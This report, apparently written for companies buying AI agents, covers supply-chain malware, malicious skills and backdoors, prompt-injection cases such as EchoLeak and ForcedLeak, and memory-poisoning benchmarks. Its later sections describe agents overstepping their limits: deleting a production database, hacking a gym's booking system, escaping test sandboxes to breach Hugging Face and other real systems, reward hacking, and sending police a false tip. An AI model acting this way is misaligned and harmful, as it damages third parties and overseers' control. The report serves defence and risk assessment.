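The first three counts come from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Someone published the worm's source code on 12 May, so TeamPCP may not be behind the later waves. Tenable, another security company, counted the Miasma packages and traced that wave to a developer's stolen credential that had been in criminals' files for seven weeks. The package total for August comes from TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. None of these figures measures how many companies installed an infected version.

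The May wave reached companies that sell AI products. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) lists infected packages from Mistral AI, which trains language models, and UiPath, which sells software that automates office work. The Mistral package was the company's official one for connecting JavaScript programs to its models.

Signatures did not expose the tampering in the TanStack or Red Hat packages, because the projects' own build systems had produced and signed them as usual. There were other signs, such as a file that had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes in one Red Hat package that Unit 42 examined. The FBI recommends waiting before installing any new version, for example for seven days, which gives other people time to notice such signs.

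The worm also tampered with agents already on developers' computers. It added entries to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made the agent run the malware. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* warns that these entries remain after the developer uninstalls the infected package. The code for Miasma, which appeared online on 9 June, targets 15 AI coding agents, according to the risk-monitoring company Dataminr.

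Cleaning up is unusually dangerous because the May version checked every minute whether its stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home folder if it didn't. Cancelling the token would therefore trigger the deletion, so Sonatype advises companies to isolate the computer and remove the malware before they cancel anything.

### Connectors

A connector sits between the agent and its data, so a malicious one can read whatever passes through it. It can also send back text that contains a prompt injection.

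Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which attackers published 19 npm packages that imitated popular tools, including Claude Code. On most computers, the malware waited two to four days after stealing its first credentials. It then added a rogue MCP server to the settings of AI coding assistants such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. The server gave the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send their contents out. Because the malware didn't change the assistant's own code, comparing that code with the vendor's original would not have revealed the attack, but a list of the assistant's connectors would have shown the unapproved server.

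Attackers can also tamper with a genuine connector. Microsoft (2026) lists 32 Red Hat packages that carried the Miasma worm, and three have "mcp" in their names, which suggests that they work with MCP. In all 32, the worm stole credentials during installation. Microsoft does not report that the worm changed what those three packages sent to agents.

### Skills

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, went viral in early 2026. Its users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days that spring. About 78% of the skills had no stars or comments, so there was little sign that anyone had looked at them closely.

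The security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which belonged to a campaign it named ClawHavoc (The Hacker News, 2026). The campaign's skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and listed other software to install first, which was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. A later paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), puts the campaign at over 1,000 skills.

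Koi's result works out at 12% of the skills it audited, but this is a poor guide to public skills in general, because Koi looked at one young registry in the middle of a criminal campaign. The best broader measurement comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

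1. A search for suspicious patterns, helped by a language model that read the instructions, picked out 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time. Some 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented website.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 independently and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both agreed.

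They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the total. One actor, imitating well-known brands, was responsible for more than half. The registries removed all 157.

Few of the 157 skills are likely to be false alarms. People checked each one by hand, and the method was 99.6% precise on a test set of 300 skills, meaning that almost every skill it labelled malicious was. However, half of that set was malicious, and high precision is harder to achieve in a registry where malicious skills are rare.

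Missed cases are a bigger problem. The researchers checked a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks the test had missed, which would add roughly 80 across the whole group. Another 93% contained dormant triggers that did not activate within 60 seconds. If all of those were malicious, the true share would be about 4%, but the study does not establish that they were. The sample also leaves out MCP servers, official collections and skills that companies share privately, so a buyer can't use it to judge how safe a vendor's own skills are.

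Far more skills are vulnerable than malicious. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that this audit could not distinguish bad intentions from developers' mistakes. A carelessly written skill can expose a password even if its author meant no harm.

### Why plain-language instructions escape code scanners

A skill is mainly a document telling the agent what to do. Suppose the pump manufacturer installs a skill for handling supplier email, and one sentence in it tells the agent to send a blind copy of every message to an outside address "for archiving". The agent would send those copies itself, using permission it already has. Liu and colleagues found a real skill, named "email", that secretly copied all messages to an attacker.

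A traditional scanner looks for code that resembles known malware, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. The email instruction contains no such code, and an attacker could phrase it in many ways. The same sentence would be proper if the address belonged to the company's own archive, so judging it requires knowing what the skill is for and who should receive the data. Of the 632 harmful elements that Liu and colleagues identified in the 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in the instruction documents and 8.5% in program files.

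Unit 42 makes the related point that a malicious skill on ClawHub needs no conventional software flaw, because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The agent becomes a confused deputy, misusing its own access on behalf of the skill's author.

Scanners that use a language model to read the instructions do better, but they still miss a lot. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang compared these results with the judgement of two human reviewers. The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, a broader category than malware. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, caught 25%, and a scanner that searches for fixed patterns caught 22%. These rates apply to only 276 skills, which the researchers could match exactly to archived files. The three scanners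 disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 skills that they had all scanned.

Other registries have similar gaps. *MalSkills* (2026) introduces a scanner that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Its developers manually confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. They found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

Reading a skill's instructions alone isn't enough either. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a tool that scores the instructions before anyone uses the skill and sends high-scoring skills to a person for review, but it misses attacks that exist only in the accompanying code. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines analysis of the files with test runs and an AI agent's assessment.

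### Backdoors in the model

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so a reviewer cannot find out how it will behave by reading source code. Changing the training data changes those numbers, and someone could use it to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. A purchasing agent with a backdoored model might compare suppliers sensibly in every test, then favour one of them whenever a quotation contained a certain product code.

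The model provider could introduce a backdoor, and so could anyone who got harmful examples into the training data. An agent vendor could also introduce one unknowingly by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Screening the training data can help, but it may miss examples that look harmless individually, so a clean result could be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

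### Is this just ordinary supply-chain risk?

A sceptic could say that most of this is an old problem relabelled as an AI one. Criminals were hiding malware in software packages long before companies bought agents, and the original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread by stealing developers' credentials, much as its successors do. Amazon's problem began with a token that had too much access. The usual precautions, such as limiting what tokens can access and delaying updates, would help against all of these attacks whether or not the product contained a language model.

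This is largely right about how attackers get in, and almost entirely right about packages. A company that already manages its software suppliers well is better prepared. It would be a mistake to set up a separate "AI security" process that ignored Trivy because it is not an AI product.

The objection is much weaker for skills and models, because the harmful part may not be code. The attacker who targeted Amazon's assistant used a plain-English instruction telling it to delete files with its normal abilities. A skill can carry the same kind of instruction without containing any program, and a model's backdoor may leave nothing for a reviewer to read. Defences built for agents may not catch these attacks either. Qu and colleagues argue that most assume the agent's tools are trustworthy and concentrate on hostile text from outside. A buyer's existing software checks could cover an agent's packages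 well and still miss a harmful sentence in one of its skills.

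## Can the documents an agent reads turn it against the buyer?

An agent that handles supplier email reads outsiders' text all day, and anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send more. Unlike a harmful sentence in a skill, one in an email can reach the agent without anyone installing anything. This makes email a common route for prompt injection, which can work even when the agent's code, tokens and model are all genuine.

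### Why a model can't simply ignore hostile text

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. The vendor's instructions usually come first, followed by the buyer's settings, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email or a web page. The software can put markers around fetched text to label it as data, but the markers are only more text for the model to interpret. Training makes a model more likely to follow the vendor's instructions than a stranger's, but nothing enforces this.

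Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to receive its instructions separately from the documents it reads.

Even a perfect boundary wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent should act on some of what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignores all outside text will ignore true approvals too. It will also ignore a supplier's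 notice of a late delivery, which a purchasing agent is supposed to act on.

### From the inbox to an unwanted action

Suppose an outsider wants to know what the pump manufacturer pays its valve suppliers.

1. The outsider emails the purchasing mailbox about a delivery. Most of the message is ordinary, but one passage presents the sharing of comparison prices as part of the manufacturer's normal procedure.
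2. The email's arrival triggers the agent, and the software passes the whole message to the model along with the vendor's instructions.
3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and calls for a search of current valve prices.
4. The software checks whether the agent has permission to search the price records. It does, because comparing quotations is part of its job.
5. The agent answers the delivery question politely and includes the prices.

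The outsider never logged in to anything. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its own access on the outsider's behalf, and the only actions recorded in its log are a price search and a reply to a supplier, both everyday tasks for it. A filter could have caught the email, or the model could have recognised the trick, but those defences depend mostly on the vendor and the model provider. The buyer could have denied the agent access to other suppliers' prices or had a person read replies before they were sent.

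Some agents read a document only when a search brings it up, which makes an attack harder. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this barrier on 11 document collections. Ordinary hostile text never came up in response to natural questions, but text with a short, optimised opening nearly always did. With one such email, they got a system running GPT-4o, an older model, to send out login keys in more than 80% of trials. An agent like Microsoft's, which reads all incoming supplier email, lacks this barrier.

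### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June, when Goldman (2025) reported it in Fortune as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

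*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of an attack in which an outsider only had to send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put sensitive information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The attack could expose anything Copilot was working with, including the chat history and any emails, files or Teams messages it had retrieved.

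Several of Microsoft's defences failed in turn. A classifier meant to detect prompt injections missed the email because the email's wording seemed to address the human recipient. A filter that removed outside links did not catch links written in one particular way. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that passed requests on to other sites.

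Most of that effort went into getting the data out, because Copilot had no direct way to send it to the attacker. An agent with permission to email suppliers already has one. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out. A purchasing agent that reads price records and answers supplier email meets all three.

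Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also records no known use by real attackers. EchoLeak was a demonstration against a real product, though Chang and colleagues count it among "real-world incidents". Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so buyers could have done little about it before the fix.

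### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies also use Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns form submissions on a public website into records of potential customers. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, that affected organisations using the two together, according to The Hacker News (2025).

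The outsider had to fill in the form and put instructions in one of its fields. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with that enquiry, the agent could follow the instructions, collect other customer records and send them to an outside address. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted addresses included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought that domain for five dollars.

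Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The company told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocks one route for stealing data, but the model is as easy to manipulate as before. Noma's attack was a proof of concept, and the reports describe what attackers could have taken without identifying any actual theft.

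Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record another change that August, without mentioning ForcedLeak. To reduce the risk from prompt injection, Salesforce made its standard Agentforce actions ask for a person's confirmation before they cancel an order, reset a password or update a customer's contact details. It advised customers to require the same confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves. Salesforce's change would not have automatically covered a buyer's own "place order" action, for example.

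Similar flaws turned up the following spring. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches. The entry describes the flaws as "exploited in practice", but its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence that anyone except the researchers exploited them.

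### The ServiceNow flaws

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle IT, staff and purchasing requests. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni disclosed two problems with ServiceNow's agents, only one of which was prompt injection.

In November 2025 Costello showed that someone with a low-level ServiceNow account could leave instructions in a record, such as a support ticket. If a more senior employee's agent later read the record, it could follow those instructions, enlist other agents with more powerful tools, and copy or change data using the senior employee's permissions. The attack worked because the default settings let agents find and call on one another. ServiceNow considered this behaviour intended and clarified its documentation, which left customers to reduce the risk themselves by separating their agents or requiring supervision for powerful ones.

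The second flaw, disclosed in January 2026 and nicknamed BodySnatcher, was worse for buyers because the attacker didn't need an account. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee, skip the password and second login check, and direct an agent to create an administrator account. This was possible because ServiceNow used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts in October 2025 and said it knew of no real attacks. Training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped, because the instructions appeared to come from an authorised user.

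### How often models give way

The published results from 2026 vary widely, mainly because the tests differ. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on everyday jobs such as shopping, bank transfers and email, with an instruction hidden in the material each model had to read. In the simplest version, 35 attacks were tried once on each model. Eight (23%) succeeded against GPT-5.4 and eight against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 12 (34%) against GLM-5, 20 (57%) against Qwen3-235B and 21 (60%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few attacks, the true rate for each of the two best models could plausibly be from 10% to 38%.

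Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against an attacker that could keep trying. The user had asked only for a task such as summarising the inbox, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email. A fixed set of messages that falsely claimed authorisation succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in less than 1% of 150 scenarios. The researchers then had a second model write the emails and revise them using feedback on the assistant's responses. With three runs of up to 15 attempts each, or 45 in total, per scenario, this model succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

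The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. If a sender just said the user had agreed, the assistant recognised this as a stranger's claim, but it accepted the same permission when it appeared in what looked like the user's own words. The best of these emails also worked on other models without being adapted, succeeding in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

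Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 97%, 61%, 23% or under 1% of cases, depending on the test. A vendor's claim that its agent "blocks 99% of injections" means very little unless the vendor says what kind of attack it used and how many attempts it allowed.

The 97% figure probably overstates the danger to a purchasing department. The assistant had instructions to send emails when appropriate without asking the user, and the unwanted action was only an email. The attacking model also had advantages that an outsider would usually lack, including a copy of the assistant's instructions. But a criminal can often buy the same vendor-supplied agent as the victim and test attacks on it, and the results on other models show that an email developed against one system can work on another. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the latest agents may resist better.

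### Filters, training and plain limits

Vendors can place a filter in front of the model to catch injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the user or company policy had already authorised the assistant to act or made a neutral request. Each filter's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen manipulative email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would score 0.5. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. These results are unsurprising because the filters saw only the email and could not know what the user had authorised.

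Training a model to resist injections also had mixed results. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the manipulative emails, while SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with this training, replied to 88%. SecAlign also replied to 85% of the neutral emails, so it seems to have been worse in general at keeping to the user's request. Neither model acted on any of about 4,300 cruder injections that people wrote for a public contest. But when asked to warn about suspicious content, Llama flagged 90% of those injections and SecAlign only 55%.

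Stating the limits plainly worked better. In another test, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one thing its user had authorised and another that involved writing to an outsider without permission, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the researchers added a statement that outside communication needed the user's sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Buyers can write such a rule themselves in many products. It may not work against an attacker, though, because nobody in this test tried to forge the sign-off.

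### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can succeed by giving the agent false information about one of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would justify the action if it were true.

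To prove this, suppose an email tells the pump manufacturer's agent that a manager has approved a switch to a more expensive valve. The approval may be genuine, or an attacker may have forged it. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must place the order with the same probability, *p*, in both. It is then wrong with probability *p* when the approval is forged and 1 − *p* when it is genuine. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. More training might change *p*, but it would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

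The best reply to the proof is in the paper's appendix. The proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and it does not show that such cases exist in every deployment. An agent that can look up the manager's approval in the ordering system has different information in the two cases and can get both right. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but point out that attackers can invent endless kinds of claims and that each method of checking covers only some of them.

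For purchasing, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Companies already keep records of approvals, agreed prices and suppliers' bank details, and an outsider who can send email usually cannot edit them. Some claims cannot be checked against a record, such as a warning that an important customer will leave unless the order goes out today, but a company need not approve an order because of such a claim.

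Acting on a forged approval can cost far more than holding a genuine one. Suppose that one in 1,000 emailed approvals is forged, that acting on a forgery costs $50,000, and that holding an approval until someone checks it costs $20. Accepting every approval would then cost an average of $50 each, so holding them all would be cheaper. The proof is a much bigger problem for a company that wants no human involvement, because its agent can't ask anyone to check an approval.

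### When the instruction outlasts the email

If an agent saves hostile text from an email to its memory, it may repeat the harm even after someone deletes the email. Most of CarryoverBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, measures this.

The researchers used Nanobot, a small open-source agent program that stores information in two files. It adds the contents of the memory file to the model's instructions in every session. The other file is a task list, which the agent normally checks every 30 minutes whether or not a user is present. The attacker in the benchmark could not edit either file and had only one chance to place text in something the agent would read. The attack worked only if the agent copied the attacker's instruction into one of its own files and acted on it in a later session. The researchers tried 30 attacks through the task list and 36 through memory, and followed each saved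 instruction through five new sessions. All the tools were simulated.

| Model | Task list: agent saved the instruction | Task list: agent acted on it in the next session | Memory: agent saved the instruction | Memory: agent acted on it in the next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 10% | 22% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 40% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 57% | 47% | 31% |
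| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 77% | 67% | 44% |

The percentages are shares of the attacks attempted, so GPT-5.4's 3% is a single attack out of 30. The models differed greatly in how often they saved the instruction. Once they saved it to the task list, they nearly always acted on it. The rates in the fifth session were close to those in the first because the file stays the same and the agent rereads it each session.

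GLM-5's lower rate for memory attacks was only a partial success, because in one case where the attack failed, the model also failed to do the user's task. It had saved an instruction to send copies of social media posts to an outside address. In the next session, it published nothing and told the user that it couldn't publish, although it had published posts in the session before.

In a separate experiment with eight wordings of the planted instruction, the share of instructions that were saved varied by about 81 percentage points across models but only about 15 across wordings. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask which model a vendor's agent runs on, and to ask again when the vendor changes it.

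### A false payee in memory

In one of the memory attacks, an assistant running Qwen3-235B was shopping for computer equipment, and the page for one monitor ended with a fake customer question and answer. According to the fake answer, the shop had changed its payment address, and the assistant should save the new one for future orders. The assistant wrote the new address to memory.

In a new session, the user asked for the cheapest accessory in the shop. The assistant ordered a keyboard for 399 yuan and directed the payment to the attacker's address, citing the note in its memory. It had not looked at the monitor's page again, and the user had not mentioned payment details. No money moved because the order was only an entry in a test file.

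GPT-5.4 read the same fake answer but did not save it, and took the payment address from the official settlement section of a laptop's page. But a company shouldn't depend on the model picking the right source. In the Qwen3 case, the assistant's memory was acting as an unofficial supplier master record that a stranger could change. Checking the payee against the company's real supplier master record would have exposed the false address, whatever the agent had stored.

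### How far the memory results carry over

Nanobot makes these attacks easier than necessary by telling the model to apply saved preferences automatically, with "no confirmation needed", and to carry out scheduled tasks without asking. The later requests in the memory tests also closely matched the subject of the planted note, so Xu and colleagues treat the rate at which agents acted on saved notes as an upper limit for ordinary use.

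Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks on Hermes, another open-source agent program, with four of the models. With Hermes, the share of attacks that worked at least once in five sessions fell from 53% to 28% for Qwen3, from 22% to 6% for Claude, from 11% to 8% for GLM-5 and from 8% to 3% for GPT-5.4. Hermes has a scanner for hostile memory entries, but it recognised none of the 89 files containing the attacks. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the models, which they think were more cautious when Hermes offered them a wider range of tools.

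They also tried three defences on Nanobot that give the model more text. General warnings about stored instructions reduced Claude's failures to zero, but its score for useful work under attack fell from 88% to 79%. With the same warnings, successful memory attacks on Qwen3 rose from 53% to 72%. Labelling the stored files as untrusted cut the overall attack success rate from 17% to 3% for Claude and from 67% to 48% for Qwen3. Almost all the benefit came from agents saving fewer hostile instructions. If an agent had already saved one, the label rarely stopped the agent from following it.

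For the third defence, the researchers told the agents that they could inspect their stored files and challenge or delete suspicious entries. Across five later sessions, no agent corrected or deleted an entry. A buyer who suspects that an agent's memory is corrupted therefore needs a person to review and correct it, which is possible only if the vendor lets customers see and edit what the agent has stored.

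## Do agents exceed their authority without an attacker?

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody has stolen its token, altered its code or sent it hostile text. In most published cases, the agent was working on the task a person had given it, and the harm came from how it did the task.

One cause is specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way the user would have refused. If the pump manufacturer tells its agent to clear all open supplier queries by Friday, the agent could mark every query as closed without answering any. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) warns that agents may find loopholes that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user meant.

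An agent can also misread or lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to check with her before acting on her email, but it began deleting her inbox without asking her. Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountancy body ICAEW. Her real inbox was so big that the agent lost the original instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent programs often shorten or drop older text during a long task, which can remove a safety rule.

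Many of the worst cases began when an agent met an obstacle. When a login fails, an ordinary program usually stops and reports an error. An agent is built to choose its own next step, so it may look for another login.

### PocketOS, 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent he was using deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

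The agent was working on staging, a test copy of the system that customers don't use, when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to the news site Botcrawl, the agent then searched files unrelated to the task and found an access token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data.

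A single command deleted the database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same place, and the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS couldn't undo the deletion, but Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

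Railway already had a two-day grace period for deletions that customers made through its website. Railway's staff explained in a support thread (sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*) that the command the agent used skipped this grace period. Railway has since applied the same grace period to the command.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted the database through Railway, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion.

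### The gym booking, August 2026

On 10 August, ABC News in Australia reported that Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company, had asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, which quotes the ABC report.

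Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list to test whether the system would allow it. It then told Andrew that he had moved up to third, in a message quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). According to ASD, the agent could not reverse the cancellation.

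The booking was specification gaming, since the agent got Andrew his class in a way the gym had ruled out. The cancellation looks more like a misreading. Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent took the question as permission to try it on a stranger.

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says Andrew probably couldn't have worded the first request much better, since nobody thinks to add "without hacking anything". That seems right. A company can't list every method it would forbid either, but it can require a person's approval before an agent changes anything that belongs to someone else. ASD recommends human review particularly where an agent's actions may affect other users or outside services.

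The agent arguably strayed as far from its task as the one at PocketOS, but it did far less harm. It could affect gym reservations, while the PocketOS agent had found a token that controlled a whole company's data.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

The most serious cases come from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software. The test requires an agent to exploit a program's flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

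According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents instead found security flaws in OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet, and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Some looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in with the help of users' credentials they had found exposed online, ran programs on dozens of servers, and obtained some private data.

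Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models or datasets. However, OpenAI later found that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. Unlike stolen credentials, which Hugging Face could replace, data may be impossible to recall once it is public.

OpenAI's investigation largely explains why the agents kept going. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Most had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

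The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the problem. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to pursuing its goal. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so if cheating completes a task, training can make the model more likely to cheat again. This is called reward hacking, the training-time version of specification gaming. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this. An agent vendor that buys access to a finished model can't easily see such habits, and its customers are even less able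 to.

OpenAI staff missed several warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

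### Anthropic's disclosures, July to October 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

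In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the PyPI registry. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic first judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. On 9 September it revised that view after rerunning the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased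 towards carrying on, and that its behaviour was reckless.

Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally broke its assigned target, which made the task impossible. It tried to leave the task eight times but had no way to do so, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It then attacked an outsider's machine, harvested credentials and viewed one person's personal information. This case suggests that giving any agent a way to stop and hand the task back is a simple precaution.

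Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a further report published on 9 October 2026, covers less severe cases. Most began with ordinary tasks on the web, so they are closer to office work. The table draws on a summary of these cases in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

| Task | What stood in the way, or what the instructions left open | What Claude did |
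|---|---|---|
| Calculate results with a university's public analysis tool | The tool returned an error | Exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server |
| Fill in an online form but stop before the final submission | Claude expected another confirmation page | Submitted the form several times |
| Carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages | The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide |
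| Collect public data for a researcher at Anthropic | A state agency charged a fee for the data | Got the data without paying |

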